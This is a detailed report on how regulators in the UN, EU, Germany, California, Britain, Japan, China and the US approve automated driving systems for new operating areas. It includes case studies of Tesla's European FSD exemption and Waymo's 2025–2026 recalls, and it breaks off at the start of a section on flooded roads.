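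The authority audits the safety management system, examines the safety case and can run its own tests to confirm the results, but it still depends heavily on evidence that the manufacturer chose. The rules also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision in the assessment section, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. An assessor who uses only that section could leave a requirement unchecked.

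Monitoring is meant to catch what the assessment missed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance with reporting templates and thresholds for events that count as critical. Crashes are rare in a small new service, so the European Commission has also looked for earlier warnings. It tested several indicators on American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, following distance indicates higher risk for the crash about 88 percent of the time (a score of 0.883). Time to collision scored 0.832.

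Such indicators could expose a problem in a new city long before the crash rate does. But their thresholds need to be checked locally, because drivers in some cities routinely leave gaps that would look alarming elsewhere. The indicators also do little to detect a car that breaks a traffic rule smoothly on an empty road.

### When the area changes but the type does not

Type approval covers a vehicle type, which stays the same when a car crosses a city boundary. The drafters therefore had to decide what a manufacturer must provide to the authority when only the area of operation changes.

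On 4 December 2025, SAE, the engineers' association that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed clarifying the safety case obligation when the area of operation changes (paper ADS-17-17). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the paper but no decision on it. The question came up again in a paragraph on safety cases in the guidance that accompanies the rules, but the later proposals on that paragraph don't refer to SAE's.

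In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed a correction to the draft paragraph, which treated traffic behaviour as part of the operational design domain (ODD). WMG considered this wrong because the ODD does not define behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that WMG wanted the paragraph to mention traffic behaviour alongside traffic laws, and to include the question of whether the new area has denser traffic or new types of road user.

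By summer, the paragraph had two parts, both still in the square brackets that mark unsettled text. A new area within the existing operational design domain (ODD) might need no change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. But if the area has traffic laws or behaviour that the automated driving system (ADS) has not yet shown it can handle, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal to remove the brackets and keep the text.

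Suppose an authority has approved a robotaxi for dry German city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, and it drives in Munich. Three possible moves show how the paragraph would work:

- **Augsburg**, a smaller city nearby, has the same laws and similar traffic. The company checks the conditions and may be able to leave both the ODD and the safety case alone.
- **Münster** has the same laws but far more cyclists. The written ODD still fits, yet the company probably has to amend the safety case, because the cars will meet denser streams of bicycles than anyone has tested.
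- **Salzburg** is across the Austrian border, where a flashing green light warns that the green phase is ending. The safety case needs evidence that the car handles this and every other Austrian rule that differs.

Münster is a harder case than Austria because no text defines how many more cyclists amount to different behaviour, whereas a lawyer can list the differences between German and Austrian law. The company makes this judgement first, and if it decides that Münster is much like Munich, it may see no reason to tell the authority.

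The working party on automated vehicles sent the completed guidance document to the forum for its session of 16 to 20 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public summary describes the structure of safety cases but doesn't give the final wording on new areas, so a company planning to enter one should check the final paragraph on this before relying on the summer version. The guidance interprets the obligations in the regulation and cannot create new ones.

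### When another country's authority decides

Mutual recognition saves the manufacturer from repeating the whole approval process in each country, but an authority may have to judge evidence about traffic it has never dealt with. For example, a German authority could examine whether a car obeys Italian priority rules, and Italy would then accept the approval.

The draft of Regulation 185 contained a paragraph on the competence authorities need. Switzerland asked whether it also applied to a country that receives an approval granted elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The people who know the local roads best may therefore have no formal role in the assessment.

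Under one proposal discussed in the UN forum, an authority planning an approval for several territories would notify the other territories' authorities at least 30 days beforehand, with a period for review and a way to settle disputes. The carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA oppose compulsory notice, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS Session 13*. They would accept sharing the documents on safe operation and a list of the territories where the system complies with the rules. Their version is quicker, but a foreign authority would want to question that list before the approval takes effect.

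Retraining raises a similar dispute about how much an authority should see. A Dutch paper from October 2026 suggests auditing how a company manages its AI development, including its data, tests and control of changes. An authority that trusted this process would not have to reapprove a model after every update, which would suit developers who retrain often. But retraining a model for one city can make it drive worse in another, and an audit of the process might not reveal that a particular update had done this. Japan has separately proposed examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, since the causes of such a model's mistakes are hard to trace.

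Britain and its vehicle approval agency are also considering whether authorities could approve an ADS as a separate unit, much as they approve tyres or lights. A supplier could then avoid a full assessment for every car model that uses its system. The agency thinks dividing responsibility between the supplier and the carmaker, each of which might hold information the other needs, could cause problems. Sensor positions and braking also differ from car to car, so some tests would still require the finished vehicle.

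Driver assistance systems have their own rules, including UN Regulation No. 171, under which EUR-Lex shows that responsibility stays with the driver.

### The European Union's type approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), adopted without waiting for the UN, already allows type approval of driverless vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver.

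The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). The automated driving system (ADS) must recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. It must anticipate leaving the ODD and bring the vehicle to a safe stop at the boundary. It must also obey the traffic rules of the country in which it operates, which may be the requirement that takes the most work for a company arriving from abroad.

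The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable transport service and comparable situations within the system's operational design domain. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, using accident data where available. A company that expands into a district where human drivers are safer may therefore need a stricter target there, even if its car is unchanged.

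Approval authorities check the evidence themselves or through technical services, which are specialist testing organisations. The manufacturer's submission includes the ODD, and the certificate comes with an operating manual that lists restrictions such as speed limits or a ban on driving in snow. Under the EU's general law on type approval, the manufacturer must report changes to these documents, and the authority decides whether they require an extension or a new approval. Raising the speed limit in the ODD from 50 to 100 km/h clearly has to be reported, but adding a town may not if the documents describe kinds of road instead of naming places.

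A software change can itself trigger a review of the approval. An identification number links the approved software to the certificate, and the car records the software version with events such as a collision or an emergency stop. Investigators can use these records to find out whether a fault arrived with an update, but the number doesn't show whether an update that worked in one city would work in the next.

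The EU has so far also limited how fast such services can grow, by allowing no more than 1,500 registrations of each driverless vehicle type per year across the Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) provides the technical rules for lifting this cap, starting with automated parking, but the cap still applies to robotaxis.

The amendment contains a clearer rule on changed conditions than the original, but only for parking. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new ramp in a car park. Cars using these parking systems travel at 30 km/h at most. For robotaxis on public streets, the regulation imposes a more general duty to manage safety over the vehicle's life, including in new traffic scenarios.

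A European certificate alone does not allow driverless cars to operate in a city. The regulation leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles circulate and how safely local services run, and does not require them to define any operating areas.

### Approving the area in Germany and California

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it will operate. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle at national level. An authority chosen by the state government then approves the operating area. The vehicle must also be registered, and a "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes.

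A new district requires a new decision even when the car, the software and the written operational design domain (ODD) stay the same. Local officials may know that a school lets its pupils out onto a narrow road, or that a junction floods. They are much less able to judge whether a neural network can handle either situation, so they depend on the vehicle approval and the company's own evidence.

The streets inside an approved boundary can also change, and the company or the authority then has to notice that the evidence no longer matches them.

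California splits approval between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits a manufacturer to run driverless vehicles on public roads within a stated ODD, which includes the geographic area. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits the company to carry passengers. It looks mainly at the service, including how the company protects riders and what happens when a car stops with someone inside. A company needs approval from both agencies to sell rides in a new county.

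Waymo's latest expansion in California shows how much area a single approval can add. The DMV approved driverless operation in a much larger part of the state in November 2025, and Waymo wrote to the CPUC in January 2026. The August approval for 18 counties more than triples the company's service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, the Los Angeles Times reports. The service area will eventually stretch from Santa Clarita to San Diego in the south and from Sacramento to San Jose in the north, including communities in Marin and Napa counties.

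Waymo had legal permission to operate in some of these places before it was ready to do so. It was about to open in San Diego but was still validating its technology in Sacramento, and it said its own safety framework would guide a gradual expansion. This is a reasonable way to run a service, but it means that the company, not the CPUC, decides when the evidence is good enough for each city. Approving one city at a time would give officials another look at the results before each launch, but it would require many more applications about roads that may hardly differ.

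Both regulators can also suspend a permit or narrow its conditions after granting it. An area permit lets an authority close one district to the cars while the service continues elsewhere.

### Britain, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval of the technology with conditions on where it may be used. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which the government authorises it. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Operators of vehicles with no one in charge on board need a separate licence. For taxi-like services, the Act adds a permit that requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical part of approval. In July 2026, he wrote that the Act still needed secondary legislation on approval, licensing and monitoring.

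Japan also requires two decisions. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and the conditions in which its system may drive. The prefecture's public safety commission then decides whether a company may run a driverless service, under rules in force since April 2023. The commission examines a plan that covers the route, the hours and the staff who supervise the cars, and it consults the local mayor. Extending the route requires a change to the plan, so local authorities can review it again.

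In China, the national government approves vehicles and local authorities control the roads. In December 2025, the industry ministry gave its first approvals to two Level 3 cars. The approvals limited one car to certain expressways in Beijing and the other to expressways in Chongqing. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and adds more detailed provisions.

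### No approval in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and may then sell it. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but they don't include a driving test for an ADS. A company can therefore add a city, a freeway or a snowy winter to its ODD without new federal approval or a federal review of its safety case. States can add their own conditions, as California does. Arizona asks mainly for a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the vehicle meets certain requirements.

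A vehicle with an unusual design may need federal permission before launch. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026 after the safety regulator NHTSA granted an exemption for its purpose-built vehicles. A robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals could have started on the same streets without an exemption.

Federal scrutiny mostly comes afterwards. Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can open a defect investigation and press for a recall. Waymo has carried out several recalls. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to renew its crash reporting for both ADSs and Level 2 driver assistance, with shorter forms focused on the information most important for safety.

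How well this works depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a misunderstood local rule causes one injury crash per million miles, and the pattern becomes clear after three crashes. Each car drives 200 miles a day, and the company needs 30 days after that to correct the fault:

| Fleet | Miles per day | Average time to three crashes | Further crashes before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 10,000 | 300 days | 0.3 |
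| 1,500 cars | 300,000 | 10 days | 9 |

The small fleet takes most of a year to reveal the problem but harms few people in that time. The large fleet reveals it almost at once, but then injures three times as many people while the problem is being fixed as it did before anyone noticed. A regulator that relies on fixing problems after they appear therefore has good reason to prefer that fleets grow slowly in each new city, though federal law doesn't require this. Illegal manoeuvres that don't end in a crash may never be reported to NHTSA.

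NHTSA is rewriting its guidance for developers of automated driving systems. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, and the possible chapters include safety cases, driverless deployment and obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These topics cover much of what a company should examine before it moves a system to a new area, but the guidance will be voluntary, so companies will not have to show the results.

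### One robotaxi from Phoenix to Munich

A company that had run self-driving cars in Phoenix for three years and wanted to expand to Munich would have no government certificate of its system's safety, because the United States never issued one. It would have a crash record and a safety case, both based on driving on wide streets with little rain. Its cars would also need European approval for ordinary equipment such as lights and brakes.

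The applicant could not use Regulation 185 today, because it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The applicant would first need approval for the vehicle under existing EU or German rules, and then approval for an operating area from the Bavarian authority. The table compares these two steps with what would happen if Munich relied only on the American federal approach.

| | Approval of the type | Approval of the area | No approval in advance |
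|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first driverless ride | Safety case, tests and evidence on German traffic rules | A defined set of Munich streets and a plan for supervising the cars | The company certifies the vehicle itself |
| Who checks | The KBA or another EU authority, with technical services | An authority chosen by Bavaria | The company, then the regulator after a problem |
| Adding Augsburg | Perhaps nothing, if the ODD already fits | A new decision | Nothing |
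| Adding the autobahn | New evidence and a change to the approval | A new decision | Nothing |
| Retraining the model | A review if the update affects the approval | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Most likely to miss | A local habit or an odd junction | A weakness inside the software | Any fault that has not yet caused harm |

The company might overlook a difference in the rules for passing trams. At some tram stops in Munich, passengers step straight from the tram into a traffic lane. German law lets drivers pass the stopped tram on the right only at walking pace, and requires them to wait if necessary. A self-driving car from Phoenix may treat the tram as a large parked vehicle and pass it at 20 mph, slowing only once it detects someone in the lane.

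An engineer assessing the vehicle type should find this problem because the rule is in the German traffic code, but only if someone turns the rule into a test. A Bavarian official may think of it sooner from having stood at such a stop. But the official can't tell from a map whether the software will slow down, and would have to ask for a demonstration or keep those streets out of the first operating area. Under the American approach, the company might learn of the problem from a frightened passenger or an injury.

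The area permit is less useful for catching problems introduced by later software updates. Suppose that a year after the permit is granted, the company retrains its model to handle dust storms in Phoenix better and sends the same version to Munich. The streets covered by the permit have not changed, but the update could have made the car worse at recognising people who step off a tram. The company's own regression tests are the first chance to detect this. The authority that approved the vehicle type has a second chance, but only if the company reports the update as significant.

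## Tesla's European approval and whether it holds in other countries

Tesla's FSD Supervised is a Level 2 driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. It can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, a name that Germany's transport ministry considers misleading. Since October 2026 Tesla has called the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

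The Netherlands approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, and eleven other EU countries now accept that approval. A committee of all 27 member states may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to the whole EU. The question of whether safety evidence from one place holds in another came up twice. Tesla first had to show that a system that had driven billions of miles, mostly in North America, was safe on European roads. Officials in other European countries then had to decide whether the evidence that convinced the Dutch was good enough for them.

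### An exemption from the rules

UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance systems, forbids some of what FSD Supervised does, so Tesla needed an exemption. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence from the application, lists five requests. The system would be able to:

1. start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually;
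2. do the same on all other roads;
3. start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver to pay attention;
4. take bends with more sideways acceleration than the permitted 3 m/s²;
5. sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to match the surrounding traffic.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the applicant shows that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains. One country grants a provisional approval for its own territory, and others may recognise it. The approval becomes valid across the EU only if an EU committee votes for it, which requires the support of at least 15 countries that together have 65 percent of the population. Ford's hands-free system went through the same process, but only for certain motorways, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla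 (ex FSD)* (2026). Tesla's system works on many more kinds of road, so it encounters many more local differences.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) acknowledges in its introduction that a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver to compensate. This is reasonable for a Dutch owner in Utrecht, but if the same owner drives to Slovenia on holiday, the car may fail to follow a local rule that the driver doesn't know.

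### What the Dutch authority examined

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, spent more than 18 months assessing FSD Supervised. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it did over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system, and compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

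The comparison is weaker if the test vehicles had trained drivers, as they did in the European data Tesla has published, because trained drivers may prevent crashes that ordinary owners would not.

In April, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). One was whether RDW had tested the system in other member states, and how it had verified that the system was equally safe in all of them despite their different roads and traffic. RDW's explanation, published in June, doesn't answer this question because it gives no results by country and names only the Netherlands.

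ETSC also asked about two American investigations, one into FSD ignoring red lights and the other into its failure to warn drivers when glare or dirt degrades its cameras. RDW points out that European cars run different software, which is not comparable to the American version. The American faults may therefore be absent in Europe, but by the same reasoning, a good American crash record can't establish that the European version is safe.

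### From American to European roads

Tesla's dashboard compares FSD with manual driving on both continents, using several measures. On harsh braking and fast cornering, FSD did better than manual driving on both, but those figures put all roads other than highways together. The dashboard gives more detail on how often the car's automatic emergency braking activates, which means that the car detected an imminent collision. The table gives these activations per million miles with FSD and in manually driven Teslas:

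| Type of road | North America, FSD | North America, manual | Europe, FSD | Europe, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 31 | 119 | 8 | 113 |
| Arterial roads | 34 | 176 | 7 | 304 |
| Urban collectors (main streets in towns) | 44 | 231 | 119 | 454 |
| Local access roads | 56 | 344 | 683 | 654 |

In North America, FSD had its largest advantage on local access roads, with 84 percent fewer activations than manual driving, but it had no advantage on these roads in Europe. The manual rate on them was about twice as high in Europe as in North America, while the rate with FSD was twelve times as high. FSD kept its advantage in Europe on highways, which differ much less between countries than residential streets do.

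The European result for local roads comes from only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, over several software versions. Tesla gives a 95 percent range of 481 to 941 per million miles, but the true uncertainty is larger because the activations came in clusters. Some of the twelvefold difference probably comes from the drivers, because Tesla trained its European test drivers to intervene as little as possible, while American owners may brake before the emergency system activates. Even so, this is the best public evidence on whether the American results carry over to European local roads, and it suggests that they don't. Tesla's summary figure for Europe, a reduction of 77 to 97 percent, excludes these roads.

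The dashboard's customer crash rates for FSD all come from North America. Tesla compares them with the crash rates of manually driven Teslas in Europe and finds that FSD's are lower on most types of road. This comparison assumes that FSD would crash no more often in Europe than in North America, which Tesla would need to show.

Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of test driving in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. Manually driven Teslas in North America average fewer than two collisions of any recorded severity over that distance, so having none is not surprising. By the rule of three, the system's true collision rate could still be almost twice the manual rate.

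Tests on fixed routes in six European cities give more detail about particular situations. Tesla counted over 230,000 encounters with things such as traffic lights, crossings and cyclists. The system passed more than 99 percent of them, and none was safety-critical. It passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77. If Tesla also trained the system on drives along these routes, the results may be better than they would be on unfamiliar streets.

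The evidence on driver attention also transfers poorly. To support its third request, Tesla reports that drivers received a warning before only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes in North America. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and the cars used the North American version of the driver monitoring system. In Europe, Tesla found that over 90 percent of drivers looked at a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car changed lanes, but these were its own test drivers.

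### The dispute over crash statistics

Tesla has also published more flattering figures on its website, which its executives have cited to argue that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that the company presented these figures to Swedish and Dutch regulators. According to Electrek, ten of the 11 independent researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the method misleading marketing. The Next Web's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* explains one fault: some of the figures compare Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with general statistics that include many minor crashes.

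The dashboard's figures for North America in 2025 can illustrate how much this matters:

| Crashes per million miles | FSD | Manual | Manual divided by FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (airbag or similar restraint deployed) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| Major and minor | 0.80 | 2.05 | 2.6 |
| Major with FSD, all with manual driving | 0.20 | 2.05 | 10 |

The first two comparisons each use a single kind of crash. The third mixes the two kinds, which makes the same cars look ten times safer.

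Even the ratio of 2.5 overstates FSD's advantage, because FSD did 63 percent of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46 percent for manual driving. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, with its own crash rate on each, the ratio would be about 1.9. The dashboard avoids this problem by comparing each type of road separately, and still shows 40 to 69 percent fewer major crashes. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, for example, it would look safer than it is.

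RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims and had done its own tests. The American figures may still have influenced other countries. Reuters reports that a Greek regulator who expected to approve the system cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic".

European customers' driving has also produced data since April. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". In September, Tesla reported 12 collisions with FSD in the first five countries to allow it, and 627 in manually driven Teslas, which had covered a much greater distance. Tesla said the collision rate was 4.1 times as high in manual driving, based on more than 100 million km of driving, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*.

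With only 12 collisions, random variation alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8. The five countries (the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania) have no high mountains, and the data cover April to August, so they include no winter driving. According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, no independent body had audited the figures.

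It is also unclear what RDW means by "relevant". If Tesla's 100 million km were all driven with FSD on, its collision rate would give about three collisions in 24 million km. RDW may have counted only more serious events, or the Dutch drivers may have been lucky.

### Speeding

The main dispute between governments has been about speed. Regulation 171 doesn't let drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit, but the system that RDW approved in April allowed a margin of up to 50 percent. In a letter on 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability, according to Claims Journal. In July, France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to allow FSD because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did. A pedestrian group in Brussels found that the system exceeded the limit on 55 percent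 of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

Traficom describes two arguments for the margin. The system sometimes misreads the limit and would drive too slowly without the margin, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when nobody else does. Tesla backs the second argument with 708 random samples of European driving in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, it was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This shows that the car copies local drivers, including their speeding, but it does not answer Sweden's objection that automated systems should not break the limit systematically.

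Germany's transport ministry and Tesla compromised on a speed margin of 10 percent, and the minister then backed fast EU-wide approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). RDW approved the reduction from 50 to 10 percent on 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the highest setting from 75 to 55 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance falls from 47 m to 27 m, compared with 23 m at the limit. The change does not fully meet Sweden's demand to remove the feature. It also can't correct a misread sign. If the car misses the start of a 50 km/h zone after an 80 km/h road, the margin still allows 88 km/h.

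### Ice and bends in Finland

Finland raised the most detailed questions about whether the Dutch evidence applied to its own roads. In June, its transport agency, Traficom, was still examining what happens when the system makes a sudden mistake or the car begins to slide at speed. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, and it may be turning.

Traficom also questioned how the system overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Dutch roads offer little practice at such overtaking because the country is mostly flat. Tesla warns in its manual that the system works less well on sharply curving roads.

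Finland recognised the approval on 11 November. Traficom was satisfied that Tesla and RDW had taken winter into account, but warned that snow or slush on the cameras can limit the system, according to Tesla Mag's *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla* (2026). The agency also cited changes Tesla had already made, including the lower speed margin and the new name, but neither of these helps a driver regain control on ice. Its confidence about winter driving presumably comes from the approval documents and Tesla's several years of test drives in Finland.

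Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving* reports that Traficom told Reuters it also wanted owners to try the system before the harshest part of winter. This gives drivers time to get used to it, but ordinary owners will first use it in a Finnish winter only after the approval.

### Why other countries accepted it

The other countries that have recognised the approval are Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Lithuania and Estonia had both done so by the end of May, within seven weeks of the Dutch decision. In June, ETSC urged ministers to wait for evidence from Dutch roads. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), it also warned that Europe has no independent body to investigate these systems once they are in use.

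An Estonian official acknowledged the concern about speeding but said the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are responsible for keeping to the limit. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan etkileyici manevra* (2026) reports that Slovenia's infrastructure minister praised a system that doesn't get tired. Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* reports that Italy's transport minister called recognition a step towards innovation.

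None of these four reasons is based on how the system drives on the country's own roads. Legal responsibility determines who pays the fine, but it does not help a driver notice a mistake sooner. The eleven recognitions therefore provide little independent confirmation, because the countries largely relied on the same Dutch assessment. Italy did add a condition that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which removes much of the benefit Tesla wanted from the exemption.

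France has done more of its own checking. Since September, engineers at its testing organisation UTAC have been assessing two Teslas on French roads and reviewing data from RDW and Tesla. Tabarot expected results before the EU vote, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*.

### What remains confidential

Outsiders can check Tesla's published calculations but not the reasoning behind RDW's decision:

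| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| RDW's tests | Number of runs and hours; a general description of the conditions | Pass criteria and detailed results |
| Comparison with Teslas that lack the system | RDW's conclusion | The figures behind it |
| Tesla's application | The dashboard, since 1 September | Other documents that RDW reviewed |

RDW says it must protect commercially sensitive information. Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024 and in April 2025 asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. RDW told Reuters it makes its own decisions about what to withhold. Regulators in six other countries also declined to release test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European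 rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the tests could not be public.

A company may have good reason to keep its software design secret, but publishing a pass rate at Dutch roundabouts would reveal little about that design. Publishing such results would let Spanish or Swedish officials see which conditions in their own countries the tests left out.

Statements by two regulators give some indication of what the undisclosed evidence shows. Norway's road authority, which has seen data from RDW, has told drivers that the safety figures on Tesla's website are better than those in the data regulators are reviewing. RDW described the system in April as "safer than" other driver assistance systems, but in June as "at least as safe as" them. The weaker June wording is enough for Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety, but it does not support the claim that the system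 will reduce crashes.

### The December vote

The agenda for 15 December lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", after two meetings without one. The twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6 percent of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). They are also free to vote against it, as Finland has pointed out. If all twelve voted in favour, the count would be:

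| In favour | Countries | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Without France, the total would fall well short even with Spain, which has about 11 percent of the population. The French road tests could therefore matter a great deal, both as evidence from a second large country and for the result of the vote. ETSC opposes approval, but it knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

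If the committee rejects the request, the Netherlands has to withdraw its approval within six months, which would also end other countries' recognition of it. More than 70,000 drivers were already using the system by September.

If the committee accepts it, the system can go on sale in all 27 countries about three weeks later, including countries where no customer has yet used it. The Commission would then have to adapt the rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same exemptions. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of annually. These reports would be most useful if they listed crashes and driver interventions separately for each country. Otherwise, the Dutch figures could hide a problem in a country with far fewer Teslas.

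## Waymo's recalls and what they show about widened domains

Waymo filed three recalls of its driverless cars between December 2025 and June 2026, while it was expanding to new cities and to freeways. The cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into freeway roadworks and entered floodwater. None of the recalls sent cars to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can install new software remotely or narrow the conditions in which the cars may drive. US recall law still requires it to file public reports, which help to establish whether the wider domain caused each failure.

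| | School buses | Freeway roadworks | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and vehicles | 25E084; 3,067 | 26E035; 3,871 | 26E026; 3,791 |
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| First response | New software, from day 44 | Limits on freeway driving, after a review that began on day 9 | Limits by weather and place, the same day |
| Software fix | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 |
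| What followed | Cars passed more buses | Cars entered more closed lanes in October and November | Waymo halted service in four cities in May |

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). To prepare, it simulated scenarios, varying how its own car and other road users behaved, and agreed on procedures with the California Highway Patrol, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

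The first failures in the recall happened in Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The company's internal Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

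On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In its report, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

The first mitigation probably failed because it was aimed at planned ramp closures, which have a known place and time, so staff can block the ramp on the map before the crew arrives. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and entered the coned-off area from the next lane. A map entry helps less in that case because the car still has to see where the cones begin. If the planner also treats a gap between cones as a way around a hazard ahead, better information about closures won't stop the car from driving through the gap.

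The June software dealt with these faults more directly by improving recognition of roadworks, giving them more priority over other hazards and slowing the car whenever it might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the software.

The fix did not last. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). In one incident on 5 November, three cars entered roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

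California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The department complained that the Burlingame incident happened despite the earlier restrictions and fixes, according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

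Of the three cases, this one has the clearest link to a widened domain. Cars confined to city streets can't enter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo recalled only the cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The first events happened in a city where Waymo had carried the public since 2020, so the new element was the type of road. City streets have roadworks too, but experience with those did not prepare the cars well enough for closed ramps and long rows of cones at freeway speed. Adding freeways to an operational design domain (ODD) also adds their roadworks, unless the developer excludes them.

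### Flooded roads

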